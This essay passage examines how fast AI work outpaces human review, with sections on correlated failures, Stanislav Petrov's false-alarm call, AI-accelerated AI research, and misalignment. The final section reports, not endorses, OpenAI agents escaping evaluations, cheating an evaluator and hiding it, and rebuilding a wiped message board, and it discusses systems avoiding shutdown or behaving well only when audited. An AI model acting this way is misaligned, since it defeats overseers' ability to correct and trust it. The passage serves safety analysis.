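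OpenAI's researchers gave their agents much more work as the agents improved. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked. The failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell, but if those rates had applied to all the agents' work, the amount needing a person's help would still have grown about eightfold. This is only a rough illustration, because the researchers also changed what kinds of work they delegated.

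A researcher who spent the whole day checking agents' work would have 84 minutes for every eight hours of it. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers ran at least 16 agents at once. If all those agents worked a full day, each researcher would have at most half an hour to check each agent's work. Checking takes longer when mistakes are hidden, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

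By April 2026, AI was generating 75 percent of Google's new code, which human developers then reviewed (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). That month, Boonstra (2026), a Google software engineer, wrote that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

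The 88 percent figure shows that people are still heavily involved, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch. A developer may contribute to a change by describing what she wants and then barely read the result. Software is also easier to check than most work. Reid and colleagues point out that programmers can test code automatically and errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer, and a mistake early in a long plan affects every later step.

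### From many injustices to one catastrophe

Fifty thousand wrongful denials would be a disaster for the people refused, but a society could survive them and put many of them right. For fast, unreviewed decisions to cause a catastrophe on the scale of a whole society, four things would normally have to happen together:

1. Organisations give AI control of many things that people depend on.
2. The systems fail in the same way at the same time.
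3. The effects are irreversible, or become so before anyone can repair them.
4. Nobody can stop the systems in time.

The harm relation uses averages, so it can't show why the second condition matters so much. If 20 power companies each have a control system with a 1 percent chance of serious failure in any year, an average of one company fails every five years. If the systems are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is practically zero. But if all 20 companies use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, there is a 1 percent chance each year of losing all of them. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a company that fails alone can get power from its neighbours, which is impossible when they have all failed too.

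Earlier failures met some of these conditions. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The failures were correlated, but engineers could withdraw the update and repair the machines. Breeden cites the episode as a warning to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. In the Flash Crash, an automatic trading pause worked. Robodebt ruined lives, but Australia's courts and parliament kept functioning and eventually dealt with it.

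Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. They also distinguish a recoverable disaster from human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control over the future. That loss of control could happen gradually, without an accident, if institutions came to depend on AI so heavily that people could no longer take back decision-making. Delegation alone wouldn't cause it, because people who keep the authority and skill to replace a system can still change their minds.

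The four conditions aren't independent. Competition may push companies to adopt the same leading model, remove slow approvals and neglect backups, which would make all four conditions more likely to occur together than if each had a separate cause. But the connection also means that one measure, such as keeping separate manual controls for a power grid, can block several routes to disaster.

### Stanislav Petrov and nuclear warning

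On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow. A satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missiles.

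Petrov was a good reviewer partly because he knew things the system didn't take into account. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. His reasoning about the number of missiles would have failed in November 1979, when American warning computers displayed a full-scale Soviet attack after data from a training exercise got into the live system. Officers recognised that alarm as false because separate satellites and radars showed no missiles.

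A more capable system might have recognised the sunlight. But greater capability can still raise the risk if leaders stop checking the system's alarms. Suppose an old system raises one false alarm a year and officers catch 99 in every 100, so on average one gets through each century. A new system raises a false alarm only once in 25 years, but leaders trust it enough to act without checking, so four get through each century. Engineers also can't measure how reliably a system recognises a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. They have to rely on simulations, whereas collision avoidance systems in aircraft have a long record of use on real flights.

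An AI could cause a nuclear war even if governments delegated few decisions to it, because one wrong decision could be enough. A government can't recall a ballistic missile after launching it, so human review before the launch is very valuable even if it slows some responses.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Both are political commitments, with no inspections to verify them. The American and Chinese statement covers only the decision. A president who has ten minutes and an AI's confident report of an attack would formally be in control, but might have no more chance to disagree than the doctors who signed Cigna's refusals in batches. The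 2022 commitment is better in this respect because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

### AI development that outruns its reviewers

AI development could meet the four conditions more slowly. Agents already write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If they introduce a flaw that reviewers miss, it could end up in a model that thousands of organisations use and that might help build its successor. Many systems could share the flaw before anyone understood it.

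There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports on a study of Anthropic's internal data by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI but found that people still controlled the research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. The results may differ because of real differences between the companies as well as different ways of measuring.

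Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR worked with Anthropic's data from mid-August to late October. In roughly the same 11 weeks, Anthropic finished training two more models. This shows how quickly the subject of an outside review can change, though it doesn't mean that nobody checked those models, since METR was studying the pace of development. Anthropic also redacted much of the report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

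Several AI company leaders have proposed slowing down. In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki called for an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

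METR's 11 weeks would fit within that wait. Whether the wait would be long enough depends on what reviewers can see and whether they can refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outside evaluators can usually examine and warn but cannot stop anything. The researchers want each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If building fell from six months to two while checking still took three, the public could see that reviewers were falling behind. But a laboratory can shorten its checking time by checking less, so somebody independent would also have to judge the quality of the checks.

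A company that waits alone may lose its lead. President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, both opposed the September call. Narayanan and Kapoor's experiment suggests another objection, that AI won't outpace human researchers soon if it still lacks the judgement for open-ended work. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't know how to let AI fully improve itself safely. It would make more sense to decide how much time reviewers need before they fall behind.

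### An error or an aim

All the routes to catastrophe described so far could begin with honest mistakes. Many AI safety researchers are more worried about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Sienicki and Sienicki summarise the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that a highly capable system with such aims might try to gain resources or avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. The system wouldn't need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this. The argument doesn't imply that every capable system would behave this way.

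People can usually correct an honest error once they find it, but a system with aims of its own might hide the problem or find another way to do the same thing after being corrected.

The OpenAI agents that broke out of their evaluations in 2026 fall somewhere between these cases. They were apparently trying to complete their assigned tasks, but they used forbidden means. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. When OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had made to communicate with each other, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. This shows that a system can work around a correction while pursuing a task that people assigned, though it doesn't show that the agents had a lasting goal of their own.

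A random sample of an AI system's decisions should contain a proportionate share of its honest mistakes. But if the system can tell which cases auditors will examine and behaves well in those, the sample may reveal no problems. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing the sample after the system has decided and by keeping the records where the system can't alter them.

Speed makes misalignment more dangerous because a misaligned system can do more before anyone stops it, and can respond to a shutdown attempt faster than people can notice. But speed doesn't cause the misalignment. A slow misaligned system may even operate for longer, since nothing it does sets off an alarm. Holding its actions for human review wouldn't help if it had disguised a harmful one as routine.
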